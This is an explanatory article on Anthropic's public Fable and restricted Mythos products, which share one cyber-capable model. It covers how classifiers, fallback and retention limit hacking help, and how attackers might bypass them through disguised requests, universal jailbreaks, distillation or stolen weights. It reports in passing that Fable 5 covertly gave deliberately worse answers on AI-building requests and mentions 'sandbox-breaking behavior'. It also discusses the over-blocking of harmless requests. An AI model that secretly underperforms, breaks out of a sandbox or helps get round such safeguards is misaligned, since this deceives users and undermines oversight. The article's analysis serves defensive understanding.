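# Cyber-capable AI models and their safeguarded public versions: how far guardrails separate the two

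## One model sold as two products

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two products that the AI company Anthropic builds on one large language model. Fable is available to anyone with a paid account, while Mythos is restricted to users whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked. Anthropic split the two because the model is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and because the company has similar worries about its skills in biology. On most other subjects, a user would notice no difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair, released in November 2026, as "the same underlying model".

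### Some terms

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. Any skill the model has at security work is stored in the weights, along with its other skills. If a model with these weights can recognize a login page that fails to check what visitors type into it, the model can do so under either product name.

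That skill is dual use, meaning useful to defenders and attackers alike. A defender and an attacker might both ask, in the same words, whether a known flaw in a web server can be triggered from outside. The defender needs the answer to decide whether to patch immediately, and the attacker to decide whether to attempt a break-in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity work.

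The blocking is one part of what Anthropic calls safeguards, meaning everything that limits what a user can get from a model. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts for misuse and vetting customers. The most important one for Fable is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. If someone asks Fable for a program to take over a particular make of office router, a classifier should block the request before Fable replies.

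At that point, Fable's users usually get a fallback answer from a weaker model rather than a flat refusal. In the router case, the request would pass to a model from Anthropic's Opus line, the tier below Mythos and Fable, and the user would see a notice of the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at Fable's launch, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback works as a safeguard only if that claim is true.

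A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A user has jailbroken Fable if they disguise the router request as harmless office work and receive the working program. A narrow jailbreak works for a single behaviour, perhaps only that one router request, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of behaviours.

### Finding, exploiting and attacking

"Hacking" is a loose word for several kinds of work, which differ in difficulty and in what they are worth to a criminal.

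Finding a vulnerability means identifying a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit, and knowing which line is wrong and why. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of the present models, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Preview, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

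Finding vulnerabilities is also the easiest of these skills to score. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. On this measure, the top model has a moderate lead of 8.3 percentage points over the tier below. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells both models, and published vulnerabilities may be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

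An exploit is code or a crafted input that triggers a flaw in a way that benefits the attacker. Many flaws only make a program misbehave and never yield a useful exploit. Others matter only in combination. In *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), Anthropic explains that an attacker can link several weaknesses that look minor on their own into an "exploit chain" and gain control of a system. Preview built one for the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. It found the vulnerabilities and chained them together without human help, and the chain let someone with an ordinary user's access take complete control of the machine. Other flaws seem to take little further work to exploit once someone knows the details. For example, Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its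 security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

Carrying out an attack takes many steps, and an exploit may supply only one of them. The attacker has to learn what machines the target runs, get into one, move from there to others (lateral movement), reach the data or the controls, and avoid notice long enough to finish. To do this, a model has to plan, persist, and recover when a step fails. Anthropic, in its launch post for Fable 5, uses the term "agentic hacking" for a model that performs these stages itself. Testers measure the skill on cyber ranges, which are mock networks built for practice attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from end to end, as Techzine noted. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark with ten challenges,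 tests whether a model can plan and execute a multistage operation under realistic constraints.

Evidence about one of these skills is weak evidence about the others. Finding flaws in Firefox does not show that a model could break into a bank, and a model that cannot complete a break-in by itself may still give a skilled criminal an exploit he lacks. The safeguards also treat the skills differently. Anthropic told users in October that its public models remain available for "vulnerability finding in owned source code", along with code review, patching known issues and sorting security alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Fable 5.2's classifiers block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to see whether it holds. The public version therefore gives every customer some of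 the model's skill at finding flaws, while Anthropic tries to withhold its ability to exploit them and attack systems. It is hard to verify from a request that a user owns the code, and the ownership condition may mean little for open-source software, which anybody can copy.

### From Project Glasswing to version 5.2

The restricted model came first, and for two months it had no public version. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain such software also received access. Anthropic did not plan to release Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that detect and block the most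 dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. On 2 June it added another 150 organisations, in more than 15 countries, to the original group of roughly 50, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*.

One week after that expansion, Anthropic judged that the condition was met. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing members who had been using Preview. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Preview. Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable's safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to its early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable's performance was effectively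 the same as Mythos's. Anthropic suspended both models later in June and afterwards restored them.

The next pair, version 5.1, followed on 1 September, again split between a public Fable and a Mythos for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that the interruptions had been a major complaint among developers. Version 5.2 arrived on 9 November at a lower price, $8 and $40. In early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with it than with Fable 5.1, and the company told customers that the safeguards were as robust as before. Help Net Security reported that blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released stronger Opus models since June. Blocked biology requests now go to one of those,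 Opus 5.

If the two reductions compound, a Fable user now meets about a sixth as many cybersecurity blocks as in June. This figure is rough because Anthropic may not have measured both reductions in the same way. The drop alone doesn't show whether the classifiers became better at recognising harmless work or more permissive across the board. Better recognition would remove needless blocks without weakening the safeguards, whereas more permissive classifiers would give the public some of what Anthropic meant to withhold in June.

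### Who can use each version now

Version 5.2 was still the current pair in early December 2026. Anthropic describes Fable as available to all users, but this seems to mean all paying users. *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a guide on the technology blog Quick Online Tips, lists the paid Claude plans and the API (which lets programmers build a model into their own software) and excludes the Free plan. Fable is also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

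Access to Mythos for security work is mainly through the Cyber Verification Program, into which Anthropic merged Project Glasswing on 6 October. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three levels of access. Individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organisations can apply for the other two levels. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic grants it in collaboration with the US government. A separate life sciences programme covers biology.

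Large companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without this kind of verification, through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic first offered this access on 21 August, with Mythos 5, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

After releasing version 5.2, Anthropic widened access again on 30 November by making Mythos 5.2 available to verified security teams in the American public sector through AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work. Login rules will tighten on 15 December, when Defense Access will start requiring login methods that resist phishing and stop accepting long-lived API keys, the stored passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other.

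"Restricted" therefore has a broader meaning in December than it had in April, when it described about 50 organisations, most of which Anthropic had approached because they were responsible for critical software. Now an independent researcher with a passport and a monthly subscription can apply. Some limits remain for that researcher. Defense Access excludes exploit development, and at every level Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Fable and the several grades of Mythos are closer to one model with different levels of restriction than to two separate models.

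At the June launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the two products differ "not [in] what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow", and added that Fable 5 without its safeguards would be "exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The case for selling Fable to unvetted customers therefore rests on the safeguards. If they withstand determined attempts to bypass them, a criminal with a Fable subscription gets far less than a vetted security team does. If moderate effort is enough to bypass them, the two products are effectively the same, and the vetting mostly inconveniences honest users.

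## What it means to say that only the safeguards differ

When Anthropic says that only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, it is describing the model, but people who ask whether Fable is safe usually want to know what a criminal could get from it. That varies by criminal and can change within a week, even if the model stays the same.

### Weights, underlying capability and reachable capability

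Anthropic says the two products have identical weights. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes Fable's safeguards as a layer, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies while the model runs. Anthropic can also turn off parts of this layer. At the June launch, it planned a biology programme in which researchers would use Fable with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on.

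The two products have the same weights, so they have the same underlying capability, meaning what the model can do with the safeguards off. This is hard to measure because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that fails it. For example, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused every task on a hacking test called RemoteExploitBench, even with an access level meant for vetted defenders. Because Astra's score of zero came from refusals, it isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

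Reachable capability is what a person with a given skill, budget and amount of time can obtain from the public version, so it varies from person to person. One person asks Fable for an exploit, gets a reply from the weaker fallback model and gives up. Another has broken into systems professionally for ten years, can disguise the job as ordinary debugging and can pay for dozens of accounts.

The gap between the two products therefore has to be stated for a particular attacker, *a*:

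gap(*a*) = *U* − *R*(*a*)

Here *U* is the underlying capability and *R*(*a*) is the capability that attacker *a* can reach. As an invented example, suppose testers write 100 attack tasks that the model must do alone from a one-line description, and Mythos completes 80. A novice with a free weekend gets Fable to complete 5, and an expert team with three months gets it to complete 70. The gap is then 75 tasks for the novice and 10 for the team, though both use the same version of Fable. One observer can therefore call the safeguards strong and another call them weak without either being wrong.

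The model works alone in this example, which matters because a novice would fail at a task that needs skilled direction even with Mythos. The formula would count that failure as an effect of the safeguards, although it came from his inexperience. For tasks like that, testers should give the same person both versions and compare the results.

Published results don't always reflect the kind of attacker people worry about. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, and noted that the evaluations included no attempts to evade the safeguards. The result therefore measures the gap between the two versions for an attacker who makes direct requests and gives up when blocked.

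The novice's gap also depends on what the experts do. If the expert team publishes its method, the novice can copy it and might quickly go from completing 5 tasks to close to 70. The gap for novices stays large only while people who can bypass the safeguards keep their methods private, or while the developer fixes each weakness before the method spreads.

### The sceptic's argument

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, warned people at the launch not to be reassured by a "safe" version of Mythos. The safeguards on language models, he said in remarks carried by the Australian publication Information Age, "don't survive contact with even the laziest adversary". One can put the worry more carefully, as an argument with three premises:

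1. Fable and Mythos have the same weights.
2. Whoever gets past Fable's safeguards gets everything the weights can do.
3. Somebody can get past any safeguard.

The sceptic concludes that the public version is the restricted version, with some inconvenience added.

The premise about the weights is probably true of Fable and Mythos, though outsiders cannot check it. An episode at the launch complicates it slightly. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic listed fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model) among the possible methods. After developers objected, the company replaced this with open refusals or fallback. For cybersecurity it used classifiers and fallback from the start, so the episode does little to weaken the sceptic's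 case.

An attacker who defeats the safeguards outside a model may still not get its full capabilities, because the developer can also train safeguards into the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual outside screening and 2.0% without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work, completed 95.0%. For these requests, someone who had beaten every outside classifier would have gained almost nothing, because the model itself still refused. A determined attacker would then try to talk the model out of refusing, and the 2.0% figure doesn't measure how often that would work.

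Bypasses can also be partial. Suppose one disguised request in ten gets through, and an attack needs ten successful requests. The attacker will make about 100 attempts on average, and the developer will record about 90 blocks. An attacker who wants only a single exploit will need about ten attempts and trigger about nine blocks. Isolated outputs are therefore much easier to get past a leaky classifier than whole operations. Anthropic made a similar distinction at the launch, when it said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks, as opposed to the short, mostly simple ones in its automated test.

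This arithmetic favours the developer because it treats every attempt as independent, when a disguise that works once will often work again. An attacker needs to discover a universal jailbreak only once and can then work more or less freely. If the jailbreak also overcomes the model's trained refusals, the sceptic's premise is correct.

Anthropic largely concedes that somebody can get past any safeguard. It wrote in June that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible", and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. The premise that only the safeguards differ doesn't specify whether they can be bypassed or how hard that would be. If a bypass takes a skilled person three weeks, a ransomware gang with a rich target may think it worthwhile, but a teenager with a grudge will not. The gang would also compare it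 with paying somebody to write the exploit by hand. Delay also has some value because the software vendor may issue a patch in the meantime.

Detection is harder to assess. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. This should help it find and close jailbreaks. But closing an account does not remove an exploit the attacker has already saved, so detecting misuse a day late may protect only later victims.

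The public version is equivalent to the restricted one only for someone who can get past all the safeguards, and only for as long as they can keep doing so, whatever effort or money that takes. This should still worry Anthropic, because the full capability is always behind Fable's safeguards. They have to hold against every customer for as long as Fable is on sale, while an attacker may need to get past them for only a week. Anthropic also keeps adjusting the classifiers, as the falling number of blocks since June shows. Each adjustment can widen or narrow the gap between the two versions without any change to the weights, so a test of June's classifiers is only indirect evidence about December's.

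### Other ways to make a safer version

Fable's design is one of several, which differ in where they place the safeguards and in what an attacker gets by bypassing them.

An attacker using Fable has to get his requests past the classifiers throughout a long job and avoid losing his account. He may also meet refusals that Anthropic trained into the shared weights. These probably can't be strict about exploit writing, since some Mythos customers use the same weights to write exploits. A developer could avoid this limit by training a model to refuse more or less depending on a setting. Without such a setting, protection depends mostly on the outside safeguards, and an attacker who defeats them has access to Mythos.

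OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra as one model with different levels of access. It rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version will review code and write patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw). Vetted defenders can use Astra with fewer restrictions through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

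An attacker using public Astra has to overcome the model's refusals and OpenAI's classifiers, then avoid detection when OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra so that the company can adjust when it refuses, making it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. If clumsy attempts get the attacker flagged, later attempts become harder, at least until he opens a new account. He could instead lie to get access to Daybreak Blue, but he would have to pass an identity check, and the RemoteExploitBench result suggests that he would still meet refusals on the most aggressive work. If he got past all the safeguards, he could use a model that OpenAI considers critically dangerous.

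A developer can also train a separate, more permissive model for vetted users, as OpenAI did in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using one published flaw in a widely used web toolkit. The default GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit for the flaw. GPT-5.5 with verified access wrote one but declined to run it against a live website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both. OpenAI had trained this first Cyber model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so someone who had fully jailbroken the public model would have gained little more from the restricted one.

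Later Cyber models also differ in skill. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but worse on an evaluation that also scored the written vulnerability reports. By November, GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). ETV Bharat reports that on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

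The sceptic's first premise therefore does not hold for OpenAI's current pair. Completely jailbreaking public Astra does not give an attacker GPT-6 Cyber. To get that model, the attacker has to deceive the vetting staff, take over an approved account or steal the weights. But these barriers protect only the extra skill that the further training added, and Astra without its refusals would already be at the Critical level.

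The designs described so far leave the model's dangerous capability intact. A developer could instead try to reduce the capability itself, by leaving material on exploits out of the training data or by training the skill away afterwards. If this worked, no phrasing of a request would recover the skill. Attackers would have to supply the knowledge themselves or train the model further, which they normally can't do when the developer keeps the weights private.

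Much of a model's hacking skill probably can't be separated from its programming skill. A model that understands why a program fails is some way towards understanding how to make it fail. In biology, Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, though the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. One biology result doesn't settle the question for cybersecurity, but it suggests that a capable model may acquire a skill even if its developer leaves out the relevant training. A developer that did keep hacking skill out of a model would also need a second model for defenders.

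The bluntest option is to give the public only a weaker model. Anthropic did this between April and June, when only Glasswing members had Mythos Preview and everyone else had the Opus line. An outsider who wanted Preview's abilities had to get hold of a vetted account or the weights, or wait for another company to release something comparable, because jailbreaking Opus could unlock only Opus's own abilities. This is the best protection against clever prompting, but it also sacrifices the most, because the public loses the stronger model's help with everything else. Fable's fallback applies the same idea one request at a time. The public keeps most of the benefit, but the protection depends on the classifiers flagging the right requests.

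### Hosted models and published weights

Fable, Mythos and Astra are hosted models. They run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests and get answers. This lets a developer put a classifier in front of the model, switch to a fallback or close an account.

Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer may supply a classifier too, but can't make anyone use it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can weaken them through further training. Reachable capability is therefore close to underlying capability for anyone who has the hardware and either some skill at retraining or a copy that someone else has already altered. Attackers may already be doing this. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against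 attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint doesn't measure how common the practice is.

Once the weights are public, only releasing a weaker model and reducing capability in training, of the designs above, still offer much protection, though a user might train the missing skill back in. Publication is also hard to undo. Anthropic suspended Fable in June, but a developer has no comparable control over copies people have already downloaded.

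A hosted model can also lose its outside safeguards if somebody steals the weights. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights in August, when it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was at the Critical level. A thief with Anthropic's weights would find no difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic would run this risk even if it had never released Fable, because it has to keep the same weights on servers for Mythos customers.

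Selling Fable to the public adds the risk of distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic also runs classifiers against this, because whoever makes the copy could release it without adequate safeguards. The copy would probably be weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, because the cybersecurity classifiers should have kept most exploit material out of Fable's answers. But it could still pick up much of Fable's general programming skill, and its owner could then train it further for attacks.

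## How the safeguards work

Suppose a Fable user asks for a program to break into a company's payroll server and says the company hired him to test its security. The request includes no proof that it did. Several safeguards apply to the request. The first is the model's own training, and the last is a review of stored conversations, which may happen weeks later.

### The path of a request

Anthropic trains Fable to decline harmful requests, so the model may refuse even without a classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports tests of this training with the production classifiers off. Testers sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 94.67% of the model's answers gave no help with the harm. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to each conversation, the figure was 99.53%. Developers who use the API don't get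 those instructions by default.

These figures cover subjects from drugs to violence, so they are only loose evidence about hacking. The payroll request is also harder to judge than a plainly harmful one, because it depends on whether the user has permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so its training alone might well not stop the payroll request.

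The classifiers work whether or not the model itself would refuse a request. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the request. The probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated conversation, and the system combines both results to determine whether to block the request. The probe would escalate the payroll request because of its topic, and the classifier should block it because of what it asks for. A question about how firewalls work might also reach the classifier but should then pass.

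This arrangement takes less computation than running a second language model over every message, since the probe uses numbers that the main model already computes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the current system, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, catches bad prompts more reliably than its predecessor and costs much less. But the classifier never examines a conversation that the probe has missed.

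To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered some to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, programs that try to defeat the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

Because the classifiers also read outputs, an innocently worded request may still trigger a block when the answer begins to contain an exploit. On a long programming job, this can happen after the model has done much of the work.

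After a block, Fable stops answering, the user gets a notice, and on most interfaces Opus 4.8 takes over. Opus has safeguards too. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes blocks on requests that are almost always malicious, such as ransomware development, and on other high-risk security work. The payroll request would probably trigger one of these blocks too. When Fable's classifiers block a harmless request by mistake, Opus usually answers it, though perhaps less well than Fable would have.

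Users don't always realise that a different model is answering. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a programmer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that in July some users were convinced Anthropic had made Fable worse. An outside benchmarking group found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A notice about the switch may do little good when a program collects the answers and nobody reads them individually.

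### Thirty days of stored traffic

Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic to spot attacks spread over many requests, including traffic from customers who reach the models through another company's cloud service. If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can search these records for earlier uses and find out who tried it. The records also help it identify harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Anthropic says it uses the data only for safety and never to train new models, logs every time a person views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. If an attacker worked slowly over several months, the records of his early requests could be deleted before he finished, unless something he did early on had already drawn attention.

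Some companies don't want a supplier to keep their data for a month. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Forrester also warned business customers that they depend on Fable's safeguards but don't operate them. Anthropic has since developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own systems. In November, Help Net Security reported that the alternative was in private beta with customers including Salesforce and Stripe, and that eligible customers could use the models with no data retention until they adopted it.

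For customers in that interim position, Anthropic presumably has to rely on the safeguards that act at the time of the request. The risk is probably small because Anthropic knows these companies, but someone who stole an employee's login would benefit from the same arrangement.

### Four categories of request

After restoring Fable in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories, from the most dangerous to the safest.

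Prohibited use includes writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems and moving stolen data out of a victim's network. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Defenders regularly practise some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic still bans them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

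High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, exploit development and moving from one machine to another inside a network. Security professionals do all of this in their ordinary work, and a criminal would do it in much the same way. A classifier can't establish from a prompt who is doing the work or whether they are authorized, so Fable blocks the whole category, including the payroll request.

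Fable blocks both prohibited and high-risk requests, so a user who stays within the rules will never notice the boundary between them. The boundary matters for vetted users, because vetting provides information about who is asking. A professional tester with the right level of access can get help with an exploit. But knowing more about a customer doesn't make ransomware development much more useful for defence, and on the Opus and Sonnet models Anthropic doesn't lift the blocks on prohibited use through its self-service application.

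Low-risk dual use covers activities that tend to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can already find. Anthropic is not very concerned about these activities and expects to allow many of them, but it still blocks a large fraction because some closely resemble high-risk requests.

Benign use includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to learn how it works. Anthropic sees little or no chance of abuse here, so any block is a mistake. An activity seems to count as low-risk dual use instead if it could be a step in an attack, such as scanning a stranger's servers before a break-in.

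The cybersecurity classifiers aren't designed to catch all online crime. A phishing message that delivers malware is prohibited use, but a scam that involves no malware is outside their scope. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects they don't cover.

### The rule for finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic has a special rule for finding vulnerabilities because it can fall into either dual-use category. Under the July policy, Fable may find flaws that other widely available models would also find, but should refuse to find any others.

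The reasoning is that if several public models can find a flaw, blocking Fable would not stop attackers, who could use another model, and would only deprive defenders of one way to find the flaw first. If only Fable can find it, a block may keep it from attackers. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation, because an attacker can sometimes build one from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw.

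The line between what Fable allows and what it blocks moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so a model that finds it gives an attacker no advantage. Under this rule, each strong model that a competitor releases should make Fable somewhat more permissive.

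A classifier probably could not apply the rule precisely, because it would need an estimate of how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, as well as information about what every rival model can do.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a distinction that is easier to apply. According to the system card, the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, including the public one, but still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. Fable may also write an input that demonstrates a flaw, but not a working exploit.

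This change probably helped attackers little at the time. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find flaws in open-source projects without hints about where they are. Mythos 5.1 found at least one crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which the public could already use, found one in 79.4%. The test is a rough guide because it counts any memory-safety crash, however obvious or subtle the flaw behind it.

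The case is weaker for version 5.2. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. If Fable 5.2 searches source code equally well and the 5.1 policy still applies, any paying customer can now get findings that the July rule was meant to withhold. The evidence is weak because Anthropic sells the model and the firm is unnamed, but the bugs are the kind the rule concerned.

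### The safety margin

Even with clear categories, a classifier will sometimes put a request in the wrong one. Anthropic allows for this with a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe, so that fewer harmful ones pass. Much of this margin is low-risk dual use.

The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company wanted to offer the model's other abilities to the public without waiting for more precise classifiers, and it accepted that the wider margin would interfere with many harmless requests.

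A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise makes any request look slightly safer than it is. If the classifier blocks only requests that look dangerous, the disguise may be enough to get an exploit request through. If it also blocks requests that look doubtful, the disguised exploit request is still blocked, and the disguise only lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway. A disguise good enough to make an exploit request look clearly safe would defeat either setting.

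The safeguards were also triggered by ordinary users' harmless requests. Shortly after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and the system switched him to the weaker model. A classifier that Anthropic added after a bypass in June flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The problem persisted in version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards being triggered by unrelated tasks.

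### Why most blocks are mistakes

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. In an invented example, Fable receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then blocks 99 harmful requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about one in 200 blocks is correct.

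Anthropic could loosen the threshold, so that a request has to look more dangerous before the classifier blocks it. Suppose the classifier then wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless requests but catches only 95% of harmful ones. Anthropic could instead train a better classifier that wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless requests and still catches 99% of harmful ones.

| Invented setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
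|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99 | 1 | 19,998 | 20,097 | 0.5% |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 95 | 5 | 7,999 | 8,094 | 1.2% |
| Better classifier | 99 | 1 | 7,999 | 8,098 | 1.2% |

Loosening the threshold allows about 12,000 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. Almost anyone would accept that if the four were a beginner's attempts at something an older model would have written for him. But if one of them produces an exploit for a hospital's software, blocking 12,000 harmless requests from programmers may be the lesser harm.

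Either change reduces total blocks by about 60%, and the two totals differ by only four blocks. Distinguishing the changes requires measuring how many harmful requests the classifier still catches.

In this example, closing the account behind every block would expel about 200 honest customers for each attacker, so Anthropic can't treat a single block as proof of bad intent. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but security professionals will also accumulate them, so somebody has to look at what the requests were for. The many mistaken blocks are tolerable because honest customers still get an answer from the fallback.

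### How Anthropic rewrites a classifier's rules

The most detailed public account of how Anthropic makes a classifier more precise comes from biology. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Harmless and dangerous work in biology are hard to separate because they can begin the same way. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

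Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the blocking in August. The classifier has a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Before release, it checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

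In Anthropic's testing, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now explain a patient's lab results, discuss symptoms and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research.

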